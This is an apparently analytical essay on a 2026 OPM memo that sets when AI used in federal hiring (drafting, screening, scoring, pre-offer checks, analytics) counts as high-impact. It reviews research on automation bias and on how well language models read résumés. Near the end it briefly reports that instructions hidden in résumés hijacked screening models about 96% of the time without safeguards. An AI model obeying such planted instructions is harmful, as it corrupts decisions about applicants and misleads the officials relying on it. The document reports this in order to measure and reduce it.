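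Omissions from an AI summary are more of a problem when the source takes longer to review than a résumé. In early September 2026, officials were about to test AI interviews on applicants to Tech Force, which recruits private-sector technology experts into two-year government posts, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. AI agents would ask standardized questions, record the answers and summarize the audio for hiring managers to evaluate later. The recording is then the underlying record, and a manager who reads only the summary has not reviewed it. Listening to every interview would save managers only the time spent asking questions. The AI also helps to create the record, because the answers depend partly on how the agent conducts the interview, though standardized questions should limit this.

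A ranking that only sets the order in which someone reads the files seems less concerning. If 300 people apply and the specialist checks every application against the same minimum qualifications, the order should not affect anyone's result, unless fatigue affects the specialist's review. Each decision has its own justification in the file, and OPM's argument holds.

An AI-sorted referral list can become a principal basis for a decision when a manager stops reading it early. Managers have wide discretion over whom to interview, and one might work down the list only until ten candidates look good enough. Nobody has reviewed the files below that point, so those applicants missed out because of where the AI placed them, and there is no justification to examine. The agency might say that it made no decision about them, but M-25-21 covers actions as well as decisions, and Vought warned of risks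 where it is not "readily apparent" that a decision took place. The same sorting tool can therefore fall outside the definition when the HR office uses it but within it when a manager does.

A score that the specialist sees before opening the file is harder to classify. Suppose the passing score is 70 and the specialist, working alone, would have given an applicant 72. The AI gives 62, with every point traced to the crediting plan. The specialist reads the whole file, finds 62 a little harsh, and settles on 66, with written reasons. The applicant fails because of the AI's score, even though the specialist disagreed with it.

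Kupor requires that an official be able to confirm that an AI's score "is the one the adopted plan yields". That works if the plan awards points for things anyone can count, such as years of experience. But if it awards points for the quality of an applicant's writing, scores of 62, 66 and 72 may all be consistent with the plan, so an official could find the AI's score acceptable without showing that they would have chosen it. The simplest remedy is to hide the AI's score until the specialist has recorded their own. The agency would also learn how often specialists change their minds after seeing the AI's score.

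OPM's argument is strongest when an official reads the whole application and agrees with the AI. In one such case, a specialist reads the résumé, finds no experience negotiating contracts, and rejects the applicant, as the AI recommended. The résumé justifies the rejection, and the specialist would have rejected the applicant without the AI. The AI's output is therefore not a principal basis for the decision, whether "basis" means justification or cause.

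This specialist is hard to tell apart from one who read nothing. Kupor advised particular care with adverse recommendations, and wrote that the use should count as high-impact if the official's rationale "merely restates" the AI's without independent verification. But two specialists can enter the same words in a file when only one of them has checked them. A high rate of agreement with the AI is also weak evidence that officials aren't checking, because they will rarely disagree with a good tool. An agency could learn more by checking whether specialists opened the documents, or by planting errors in some practice files and counting how many they catch. Under OPM's model wording, an agency commits to revisiting its determination if audits show that the review is not working as documented, so poor results on these checks should prompt a reassessment.

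### Reactions to the memo

Early coverage contained little outside criticism. Government Executive and MeriTalk mainly explained OPM's reasoning. The exception was FedScoop, where Alder interviewed Anex-Ries. Anex-Ries thought the guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions for the governance process, but he added that "the devil is really in the details".

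Applicant evaluation worried him most. He said the memo lets agencies use AI, without following the minimum practices, to assess candidates, summarize their applications and make recommendations that "pretty logically will have a pretty big bearing on an employment decision". OPM's argument also reminded him of agencies that had treated a tool as not high-impact because it did not make the decision directly.

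Kupor did not exempt tools just because a person makes the final decision, and an agency whose officials simply accept the AI's recommendations cannot use his reasoning. Under the memo, applicant evaluation is generally not high-impact "when the AI output is not a principal basis", which is true by definition and exempts nothing on its own. But "generally" implies that officials who use these tools usually review the record themselves, and Kupor offered no evidence of that. Anex-Ries was therefore right to object to the overall impression the memo gives, even if its conditions are stricter than he described.

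Part of his objection also applies when officials do everything OPM asks, because AI can influence a result without being a principal basis for it. This part is an objection to M-25-21 as much as to OPM, because Kupor said he was only interpreting that policy, and an influence test would have added to it.

### The same summary under other tests

European law started from a narrower test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. If an HR specialist rejected an applicant after reading only an AI summary, OPM would treat that use of AI as high-impact, but Article 22, read literally, might not cover it because a person took part.

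The Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 more broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The dispute began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The referring German court doubted this, because the score normally determined whether the lender would do business with someone. It also saw a gap in the law, since SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

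The CJEU shared the concern. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" and warned that companies could get around Article 22 if producing the score counted only as a preparatory act. The court therefore treats producing the score as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

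The CJEU's ruling does not bind US agencies, and it concerned a probability score rather than a written summary. The table applies the court's test to the summary by analogy, alongside the presumption in OMB's 2024 policy, which covered AI that agencies used to "control or significantly influence" hiring outcomes.

| How the specialist uses the AI summary | Principal basis, as OPM reads it | Significant influence (2024 presumption) | "Draws strongly" (CJEU) |
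|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it without opening the résumé | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads it, then the whole résumé, and almost always agrees | No, if the review is real and on record | Probably | Possibly |
| Decides from the résumé, then uses the summary to catch mistakes | No | Only if it often changes the result | Probably not |

On the facts of SCHUFA, OPM's reading would probably lead to the same answer as the CJEU's. Kupor wrote that a score is likely to be a principal basis if officials cannot trace how it was produced, even when one of them certifies it. The tests differ when a specialist reads every résumé but almost always agrees with the AI summary. The CJEU gave weight to how regularly lenders followed the score, whereas OPM disregards the rate of agreement as long as each file shows an independent justification. OPM's approach suits good tools better, since officials should agree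 with them most of the time. The CJEU's is harder to evade with paperwork, because an outsider can count refusals more easily than an agency can prove that its officials thought for themselves.

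## How the memo assesses each use of AI in hiring

Kupor listed four kinds of AI use that OPM considers generally not high-impact: drafting the material behind a job announcement, helping evaluate applicants, checking a file before a final job offer, and analyzing aggregate hiring data. Appendix A of the OPM memo splits these into seven rows, including two for drafting and three for applicant evaluation, and gives conditions for each. The rows are only examples, so an agency can also use AI in other ways after assessing those uses under M-25-21.

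The conditions for avoiding the high-impact label vary by use. *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the four uses are generally not high-impact if an authorized official independently reviews and adopts the output. That condition applies to a draft job announcement. But an AI tool that influences a candidate's ranking just before a final offer is high-impact however carefully an official reviews its output. An analysis of last year's hiring is not high-impact, even if no official adopts it, as long as nobody uses it to decide about an individual.

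### The three steps in Appendix A

An agency first asks whether its use of AI falls into a category that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, or otherwise meets the definition of high-impact. It then asks whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, which depends on what actually justifies the decision. Finally, it considers other requirements, such as the law on classifying jobs or checks on the tool's accuracy.

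Kupor treated the three uses that evaluate applicants, such as screening résumés, as presumed high-impact, so an agency has to meet the conditions in the second step to remove them from that category. For the other four, such as drafting job announcements, he already answered the second question in the first step, writing that OPM would typically not consider them high-impact.

An agency that stops after the second step could misclassify a use, because some of the conditions that keep a use out of the high-impact category appear only in the third. That step can look optional because its heading refers only to "other relevant considerations". If AI explains why a candidate suits a job, for instance, the third step requires the official to record an independent conclusion, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact if that conclusion is missing.

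In every row, OPM's usual view is that the use is not high-impact if the agency meets the conditions.

| Use of AI | Presumed high-impact? | Main conditions | What makes it high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft position descriptions, evaluation statements and announcements | Possibly | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | Adoption without substantive, documented review |
| Draft job analyses, qualification requirements, crediting plans and interview questions | Possibly | The agency validates the draft against the job's actual duties before use | No documented validation before use |
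| Screen résumés and eligibility documents | Yes | The output points to its sources; an official reviews the whole package; the agency samples for accuracy | Officials approve the output without reviewing the record |
| Propose who is unqualified; write match rationales | Yes | The same review; reasons cite the application; the official records a separate conclusion | The official's reasons only repeat the AI's |
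| Rate, rank or score candidates | Yes | Each score traces to the crediting plan and the applicant's answers; an official checks and certifies it | Nobody can trace the score or review how the AI reached it |
| Check the file before a final offer | Possibly | AI flags administrative problems; staff verify any flag that could remove a candidate | The output influences rank, rating or eligibility |
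| Analyze completed hiring | Possibly | The output describes past hiring and overall patterns | Reuse for a decision about an individual needs its own assessment |

### Drafting the announcement and the criteria

CBS News reported that OPM introduced a tool earlier in 2026 that prepares job descriptions. According to Government Executive, an official at the General Services Administration said AI helps staff there classify jobs quickly. For position descriptions and announcements, the memo requires only that an official check the draft against OPM's classification and qualification standards, revise it where needed and adopt it. If the official signs it without a substantive review on record, the use becomes high-impact.

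Job analyses, qualification requirements, crediting plans and interview questions need more care because the agency later judges applicants by them. Suppose an AI-written crediting plan for the contract specialist job awards points for experience with a purchasing program the office doesn't use. An HR specialist could read every résumé in full, apply the plan correctly and still reject the wrong people. Reviewing the applications cannot catch this mistake because the specialist measures each one against the faulty plan.

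Kupor therefore required agencies to validate such drafts before using them, under 5 CFR 300.103 (eCFR, *Basic requirements*), which applies whether or not AI is involved. The regulation requires each employment practice to rest on a job analysis that identifies the job's basic duties, the knowledge and skills they require, and the factors that matter in evaluating candidates. The practice must have a "rational relationship" to performance in the job, and the agency must show that the practice was professionally developed. The regulation also forbids discrimination and bars minimum educational requirements that the law does not authorize. Someone has to check drafts for such requirements, because AI could easily add a college degree to the requirements for a clerical job, given how many private employers ask for one.

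Checking a crediting plan against the job analysis is weak validation if the same AI tool drafted both, because a match shows only that they are consistent. Kupor's instruction to validate the drafts against "the position's actual duties" rules out relying on that comparison alone. In practice, this takes someone who knows the work, such as an experienced contract specialist, and Kupor listed the involvement of subject matter experts among the conditions. An agency misses this condition if the expert reviews the plan only after the HR office has begun scoring people, even if the plan turns out to be sound.

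### Screening résumés and eligibility documents

Under this row, AI may review résumés, proof of citizenship, Selective Service registration, papers that support a claim to veterans' preference, and documents for special routes into federal jobs, such as those for military spouses, people with disabilities and displaced federal employees. It may then recommend whether an applicant is eligible.

The AI finds and extracts the relevant material and summarizes it against the criteria. An authorized official must then review the whole package, compare it with the requirement and decide on that basis. The official must justify the result from the underlying record, and the agency must ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents.

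Kupor added three conditions in the third step. The output must identify the documents behind each determination, the deciding official must still be able to access those documents, and the agency must establish the tool's accuracy through sampling and quality assurance. A summary that said only "14 months of contracting experience" would fail the first condition, but it would pass if it also named the employer, gave the dates and linked to the page of the résumé. A tool that kept the original files in a system the HR specialist could not open would fail the second condition, however accurate its summaries were.

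Kupor set no sample size or maximum error rate for the accuracy checks. They only have to be good enough "to support the official's reliance" on the tool, with particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant. That emphasis makes sense because wrongful rejections are less likely to be noticed. A rejected application normally goes no further, while a rater or manager will probably look again at one that the HR office wrongly passed.

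If AI wrongly accepts an applicant's claim to veterans' preference, that applicant gets an advantage over everyone else competing for the job. Officials therefore have to review the source documents for favorable determinations too, although the sampling may concentrate on rejections.

### Recommending rejections and explaining matches

A tool comes closer to making the decision when it proposes which applicants fail the minimum qualifications or writes a "match rationale" explaining how well a candidate suits the job. The HR specialist or manager then sees a conclusion along with the evidence. Kupor still required a review of the whole package and a justification of the result from the record, and added requirements for the reasons given.

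The AI's rationale must cite specific material from the application and the job analysis factors it relates to. "Strong communicator with relevant experience" cites neither. A usable rationale might cite a line on the second page of the résumé about negotiating 12 supply contracts and connect it to a task listed in the job analysis, negotiating contracts. The official can then look up the line and judge whether the work was comparable.

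The file must also include the official's own conclusion. Kupor assigned this duty to the "selecting official", which fits a manager choosing among candidates. But the same row covers findings that applicants are unqualified, which an HR specialist usually makes, so the duty is best read as applying to whoever makes the decision. If a manager reads every application closely but writes nothing down, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, even if the AI had no effect on the choice. Kupor presumably wanted a rule that an auditor could apply without guessing what the manager had been thinking.

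When the AI recommends against an applicant, the official has to check its reason against the application before adopting it. Suppose the AI proposes rejecting someone for "no negotiation experience". The official could record that the résumé lists three jobs, describe the duties in each and explain why none involved negotiating. That takes longer than copying the AI's phrase, but it gives the agency some evidence that the official checked the application.

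This use overlaps with the one in the previous row, because document screening also includes recommending whether an applicant is eligible. An agency whose tool serves both uses would be safer meeting the stricter conditions on recorded reasons whenever the output contains a conclusion.

### Rating, ranking and scoring

In the main text of the memo, Kupor listed support for applicant evaluation among the uses of AI that OPM considers generally not high-impact. He said this support includes résumé screening, reviews of eligibility and minimum qualifications, and candidate summaries, but he did not list scoring. In Appendix A, he extended the same reasoning to AI that rates, ranks or scores candidates. An HR director who read only the first few pages could easily miss this. MeriTalk's account, which follows the main text closely, covers screening and summaries but not OPM's view of scoring.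 Kupor seems to have included scoring deliberately, because the model wording in Appendix B also provides for it.

It is a large extension, because scores now largely determine whom a manager may consider. OPM says that under the rule of many, the agency gives applicants numerical scores, adds any veterans' preference points, ranks them and uses one of four methods to decide how many to refer. One method is a cut-off score that experts in test measurement set using data from the job analysis. Under this method, a single point can determine whether a manager sees an application. Hinton (2026) explained in *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring through Candidate Ranking* that this system replaced the "Rule of Three", under which managers chose from the three highest-ranked candidates. The OPM rule required agencies to comply fully by March 9, 2026, more than five months before Kupor's memo.

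Scoring stays outside the category only if an official certifies the crediting plan and the results. Each score must be traceable to specific elements of the plan and to the applicant's own responses. The official must also be able to review how the AI derived the score, confirm that it follows from the plan and certify it on that basis. The conditions on reviewing the whole package and justifying the result from the record also apply.

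Two hypothetical tools show when an official's certification is not enough. The first gives a résumé 20 of 25 points for negotiation because it shows three years' experience, which the adopted plan scores at 20. An official can repeat that calculation. The second compares each résumé with those of successful past employees and produces an overall score of 81. An official can sign a form certifying that score but cannot check whether the adopted plan would have produced it. The score is then the only support for the result, so Kupor considered it likely to be a principal basis even if an official certifies it.

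AI can be the only scorer without making the use high-impact. Kupor objected to AI as the sole scoring instrument "without a reviewable basis for certification", so an HR office could let AI score everyone if an official could check each result against the plan. The row also covers AI scoring that no official reviews, but every way out of the high-impact category that Kupor described involves an official's certification, so an agency that skipped certification couldn't cite the memo for support.

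The wording of this row creates two problems. Kupor allowed officials to review the derivation "including in summary form", which saves time but could mean they read the AI's own account of its scoring. That account can sound reasonable even when the score is wrong, so officials still need the crediting plan and the applicant's answers. The conditions also refer to a crediting plan "that the AI supplies", although the row is about scoring against an adopted plan. If AI did write the plan, the agency should have validated it before scoring anyone.

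Kupor left the third step for scoring blank, so scoring lacks the accuracy sampling that applies to résumé screening. This is hard to justify, because a score for the quality of someone's experience is usually harder for an HR specialist to verify than an employment date. An agency would be wise to sample the scores anyway, especially those just below the cut-off.

The table has no separate row for AI interviews. The Tech Force pilot, which CBS News reported would use a platform called CodeSignal, is closest to candidate summarization. If an agency let the AI score the answers, the scoring conditions would apply, and each score would have to be traceable to what the candidate said and to an adopted plan.

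### Checking the file before a final offer

By this stage the manager has chosen someone, and the HR office is checking that the hire complies with the rules. Kupor allowed AI to search the file for missing documents, inconsistencies, procedural errors and possible compliance problems. Approving, delaying or withholding an offer affects a person's access to a job, so he limited the AI to flagging administrative issues for staff to follow up. An authorized HR official must review the output, resolve the issues and decide whether the offer may proceed.

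If a flag could remove the candidate, the agency must check it against source documents before acting on it. If the AI reports that proof of citizenship is missing, an HR specialist has to look through the file and, if the document isn't there, ask the candidate for it. The agency can withdraw the offer only based on what the documents show, so a false alarm should result only in a phone call to the candidate.

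Delays are harder to classify. Kupor required staff to verify flags that could remove a candidate, but he also said in the main text that the AI must not be a principal basis for delaying an offer. A short pause while someone checks a document is an ordinary part of following up. But if the software freezes every flagged offer and nobody looks at it for three weeks, the flag alone is delaying the offer. The candidate may accept another job in the meantime, so the agency should treat such an automatic hold as high-impact.

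Even if the AI flags nothing, an authorized official must still make any required certification. If the HR office treats a clean report as proof that the file is in order, the AI has in effect approved the hire. Vought's discussion of risk includes a similar danger, AI that "silently declines to take an action." A missed error may harm people who aren't in the file. For example, the office might have applied veterans' preference incorrectly and failed to refer a veteran to the manager. The chosen candidate has no reason to complain and the veteran may not know, so only an official who checks the file properly is likely to find the mistake.

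Kupor also wrote that the output must not influence a candidate's "ranking, rating, or performance-based eligibility", and that the use is high-impact if the output would do so. This is stricter than his test for scoring, which allows AI to produce the ranking itself under certain conditions. The difference is reasonable because the HR office has finished rating people before the quality check, which should not reopen the competition.

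A better reading of the ban on influence is that the AI may prompt an official to check eligibility, but its output must not count as evidence of ineligibility or change a score. Read literally, the ban would conflict with the rest of the row. Suppose the AI notices that a candidate's résumé and application form give different dates for a job. The HR specialist calls the employer and learns that the later starting date is correct, which leaves the candidate a month short of the required experience. The AI's flag has clearly influenced the outcome, but Kupor can't have meant to forbid this, because he expected that some flags would remove candidates after verification. On this reading, the specialist should make the qualification decision again from the documents, as if a colleague had noticed the dates.

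### Analyzing completed hiring

The last row covers statistics on past hiring, such as how long it took, whom managers selected, how well assessments worked, and whether any group fared worse than others. No pending application depends on these results, so Kupor saw little reason to consider the use high-impact. Agencies should use only the applicant data they need. If an analysis suggests that the HR office wrongly rejected someone, the agency should refer the case to its existing correction, audit or oversight process instead of acting directly on the AI's finding.

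The classification can change when someone reuses the results. For example, an analysis might find that employees who came from small companies stay longer. If a manager then uses that finding to choose between two finalists, the agency has to assess this as a separate use of AI, from the beginning.

### One vacancy with 400 applicants

Suppose an agency advertises one contract specialist job, receives 400 applications and uses AI at every stage. This invented example shows how small changes in the workflow can move a use of AI into the high-impact category.

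The AI drafts the position description and the announcement. An HR specialist compares them with OPM's standards, rewrites two duties and notes why. The AI also drafts the job analysis and the crediting plan, and two experienced contract specialists check both against the work they do. They delete the points for a purchasing program that nobody in the office uses. The agency documents their review and adopts the plan before posting the announcement. If the office postpones that review until after scoring has begun, drafting the plan becomes a high-impact use, and all 400 applicants are competing under criteria that nobody has validated.

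The AI next checks the eligibility documents. Sixty applicants claim veterans' preference, and the AI finds adequate proof for 55 of them. The HR specialist reviews the documents for all 60 and discovers that one of the 55 doesn't qualify. If the specialist had saved time by checking only the five doubtful claims, the other 55 decisions would have rested on the AI's reading alone, and an ineligible applicant would have gained an unfair advantage over others.

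The AI then proposes that 250 applicants meet the minimum qualifications and 150 do not. The specialist reads all 400 applications, finds that six of the 150 are qualified and three of the 250 are not, and records reasons that cite the résumés. That leaves 253 people in the competition. At five minutes per application, the reading takes more than 33 hours.

To reduce the reading, the office might check a random 20 of the 150 proposed rejections and approve the rest. That would make the use high-impact, because nobody would have reviewed the other 130 applications. It would also protect the six qualified people poorly, since the sample has about a 42% chance of missing all of them. If the office drew the 20 from all 400 applications instead, that chance would rise to about 73%, which is a good reason to concentrate accuracy checks on rejections. But sampling can only show how well the tool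 works in general, so the specialist still has to review each applicant.

For the 253 who remain, the AI awards points for each element of the crediting plan and links every award to a line in the application. The specialist checks the awards, corrects 11 scores and certifies the results. After the office adds veterans' preference points, 30 candidates reach the cut-off score and go on the referral list.

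If the vendor updates the software before scoring begins, the new version might show only an overall match score for each applicant, with no breakdown by element. The specialist would still read the applications and sign the certification, but could no longer confirm that the plan yields the scores. The use would then be high-impact, even though no one in the agency had decided to change it.

The manager receives the 30 applications with the AI's match rationales, reads them all, interviews eight people and chooses one. The manager then writes a paragraph explaining the choice, citing the application and the interview. If the manager pasted in the AI's rationale instead, the file would contain no independent conclusion, and the agency would have to treat the match rationales as high-impact even if the manager had chosen well.

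Before the final offer, the AI reports a missing signature and two different dates for one of the candidate's earlier jobs. An HR specialist obtains the signature and confirms the correct date with the employer. The date does not affect the candidate's eligibility. An authorized official then reviews and certifies the file. This check would fall into the category if the software automatically canceled the offer when the candidate did not reply within three days, or if the official certified the file just because the AI had found nothing else wrong.

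Months later, the agency analyzes this vacancy together with 50 others and finds that one question in its assessment does not predict good performance. It can drop the question without making the analysis high-impact. If, in the next competition, the agency gave a manager the AI's predictions about particular candidates, it would need a new assessment.

A problem at one stage doesn't make the whole hire high-impact. If only the scoring fails the conditions, the agency has to apply the seven minimum practices to the scoring or obtain a waiver, but it can keep using AI to draft announcements as before. But the stages affect each other. An unvalidated crediting plan undermines the scoring even when every score is traceable, because the justification for each score is supposed to come from a plan the agency has properly adopted.

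### The model wording for a determination

Appendix B contains optional wording for the document that goes to the Chief AI Officer. The official names the tool, describes what it does and the type of hiring it is used for, and states whether OMB lists the use as presumed high-impact. The choices Kupor supplied are matching applications against requirements, writing summaries and match rationales, and rating or scoring candidates. All of these involve evaluating applicants, but he invited agencies to adapt the text for other uses.

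The most important blank is for "the specific facts of the workflow" that keep the AI's output from being a principal basis. In the 400-applicant example, a weak answer would be that an HR specialist reviews all AI outputs. A useful answer would give details the Chief AI Officer could check: the specialist opens every application, the system records this, each rejection cites the résumé, and specialists overruled the AI in a certain number of cases during a trial on old applications. The official then marks the use as high-impact or not and adds a concise explanation.

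An agency that only fills in the blanks on the form may leave out some of the evidence for its finding. Near the end, the official states that the finding rests on the "workflow, controls, testing, and monitoring described above", but the paragraph for a use that is not high-impact prompts only for the workflow. Examples of controls, such as sampling and performance monitoring, appear in the separate waiver request. Government Executive reported that the notice to the Chief AI Officer should describe these controls, which is good advice. An HR office should add a paragraph on how it tested the tool and how it will check that officials are reviewing the record.

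One determination can apparently cover many vacancies, because agencies enter a type of hiring action on the form, not a particular job. Vought also told agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, where possible. But under the model wording, the agency commits to reconsider its determination after a material change to the tool, the criteria, the workflow or the context. The vendor's new scoring screen would be a material change. An increase from 400 applicants to 4,000 could be one too, because reading every application for five minutes would take more than 330 hours, and the office might no longer be able to do what its determination describes.

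## Evidence on whether officials review AI output independently

OPM's exemption depends on officials judging applications for themselves after seeing the AI's assessment. Two well-known biases can prevent this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly, as when an HR specialist approves a list of proposed rejections without reading it. Anchoring is the tendency for the first number or opinion people see to influence their later judgment, even when they think the case through. A specialist who reads the whole file but settles on a score close to the AI's may be anchored, which is much harder to catch than automation bias.

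The best recent experiments tested online volunteers, private recruiters and European HR staff, not federal HR specialists, so their results need some translation.

### People who followed a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 US adults to choose job candidates with help from an AI that sometimes favored one race. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and the researchers had matched these four for quality using ratings from other volunteers. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him.

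Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other three rounds, a simulated AI gave balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real models ranked similar résumés, either matching the measured rates or reversing them. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose both White candidates and only one of the others.

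| Simulated AI advice | Jobs paying $110,000 to $135,000 | Jobs paying $30,000 to $35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favors White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favors non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI's advice was moderately biased, participants favored White candidates about as often as it did. They followed it slightly less closely when it recommended candidates of only one race. Even participants who called its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates for the better-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no advice.

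The advice changed who got an interview, but each of these choices could still be justified in the file because the four candidates were equally qualified. OPM's test can miss this kind of influence, since a choice can be justified even when the advice caused it.

The equal qualifications also limit what the study shows about screening. Participants had no better candidate to find, so they lost nothing by following the AI, and a sensible person might use it to break a tie. The result therefore doesn't show that people would reject a clearly qualified applicant on an AI's advice. The participants were also working for a flat $8.65, with under a minute per résumé, and some were careless. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, because the participant had picked the unqualified man. They dropped others because of an error in the simulated advice, which left 1,526.

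The University of Washington's announcement of the study, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), reported that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations. In the paper itself, Wilson and colleagues describe the drop only as a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant. For Asian candidates, the trend came from participants choosing them less often for low-paid jobs. This evidence is too weak for an agency to rely on such a test to make its reviewers independent.

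### Professionals who overrode the AI and still absorbed its bias

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The HR staff chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of real people who had earlier done as many addition problems as they could in five minutes. The HR staff's pay depended on how well one of their choices had done, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

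One group had no AI. A second got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals often disregarded the AI. Even when its grades clearly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following it. The generic model still influenced their decisions. Professionals working alone slightly favored women, while those with the generic model favored men. Despite the warning, professionals were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one.

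These people were in a sense thinking for themselves, and an agency that counted overrides would have concluded as much, but they rejected good advice and still picked up the bias. An override count is therefore useful in a determination only if the agency also checks whether the overrides were right.

The study's applicants were short profiles with six traits, such as age and income, and the job was mental arithmetic. A federal résumé contains far more for a specialist to consider. In interviews afterward, participants asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. Federal qualification standards provide some of that guidance, at least for requirements an official can look up.

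### Where AI improved the choice

Several studies, mostly of interviews, found results favorable to AI. In *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters chose finalists using information from AI interviews, and others worked from résumés. The first group's finalists passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher. The AI ratings helped most where résumés were weakest, raising AUC by 0.18 for junior candidates and 0.08 for the rest. AUC measures how well a forecast separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

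A larger study covered 70,000 applicants at a recruiting firm. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by an AI voice agent were more likely to receive offers and stay in their jobs. Human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, the experiment automated only the interview.

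*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared professional recruiters with a commercial AI tool by having both score the same interviews with applicants for US technology jobs, then looking up the applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior it was. The share of women on the AI's shortlists was also over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of candidates from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher.

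Even without AI, the recruiters anchored their later scores to the one they gave an applicant's first answer, and their scoring varied with the time of day. Someone reading 400 federal applications could easily have similar trouble, so human review is not automatically fair.

These results complicate the case for independent review. If an AI score predicts success better than a recruiter does, an official who follows it may hire better people than one who insists on an independent view, yet fail OPM's test. But the AI in these studies gathered or scored interviews, which contain information a résumé lacks, while a résumé summary only condenses what the official already has. HR specialists also have to enforce the written requirements of a federal job, even when a rejected applicant would have done well, and success in the labor market a year later doesn't show that an applicant met those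 requirements.

### Changing the order of work

Hiding an AI score until the specialist has recorded their own is an example of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, because it interrupts the habit of accepting an answer already on the screen. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes research showing that cognitive forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did.

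Forcing measures, which are meant to make people think for themselves before accepting AI advice, don't always work. In a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice, particularly among participants who disliked effortful thinking. Risk of violence is a matter of judgment, as is the quality of an applicant's experience. Whether a résumé shows a year of negotiating contracts is often easier to settle, so forcing measures may work better for that question, though this is a guess.

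Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Kupor's requirement that outputs point to their sources makes checking easy when the AI finds something, because the specialist can read the cited line in seconds. But most rejections rest on something the AI did not find, and to check that, the specialist has to read the whole résumé, which is the task itself. The requirement therefore makes favorable findings much easier to check than adverse ones, even though adverse ones do more harm to applicants.

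Kupor also relied on the requirement that officials give written reasons. Neither the American volunteers nor the European professionals had to give any, so those two experiments don't show whether the requirement works. It ought to help if officials have to cite the application, but much less if they can edit a paragraph the AI wrote.

An agency could use its own files to test whether its officials review AI output independently. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone, people with an AI prediction, and people with a prediction linked to evidence, while measuring decision time, corrections and the severity of errors. It calls a nominal human check weak evidence unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. A federal HR specialist has the authority, and the memo requires access to the information, but it is doubtful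 that the specialist has enough time.

### How accurately models read résumés

Weak review matters less if the tool is good. The most useful recent test is in *Can AI Judge You?*, which Roy, Majumdar and Deb published in November 2026. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, so they knew what each résumé contained. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, judged the résumés: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

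All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rates for missing required qualifications ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If those rates held for 150 unqualified applicants who each lacked one requirement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would catch about 130 and MiniMax-M3 would catch 39, and the rest would appear qualified. Kupor told agencies to pay particular attention to accuracy in rejections, but a sample of rejections cannot reveal these errors because they let unqualified applicants through.

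Scores from 0 to 100 responded to changes in qualifications more than yes-or-no verdicts did. When three required qualifications were removed from a résumé for a software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 but still shortlisted it every time. A minimum-qualifications check is a yes-or-no question, so an agency should test the exact question its tool will use. Scores also need adjusting for each model, because the cutoff that best matched a model's own shortlist decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others.

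Comparing candidates side by side was worse, because Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were more likely to pick the weaker of two résumés if it was shown second. Scoring each application separately avoids that problem. Applicants can also hide instructions to the AI in their résumés. Such instructions succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards. Separating résumé text from commands and setting explicit permissions cut this to under 6%.

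Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, described an earlier audit in which some systems discriminated significantly, especially against Black men. The audit's main finding, as reported in *BiasLab* (2026), was that the models favored White-associated names in 85% of cases. The models ranked résumés by their similarity to a job description, which is a different method from asking a chatbot to evaluate an applicant.

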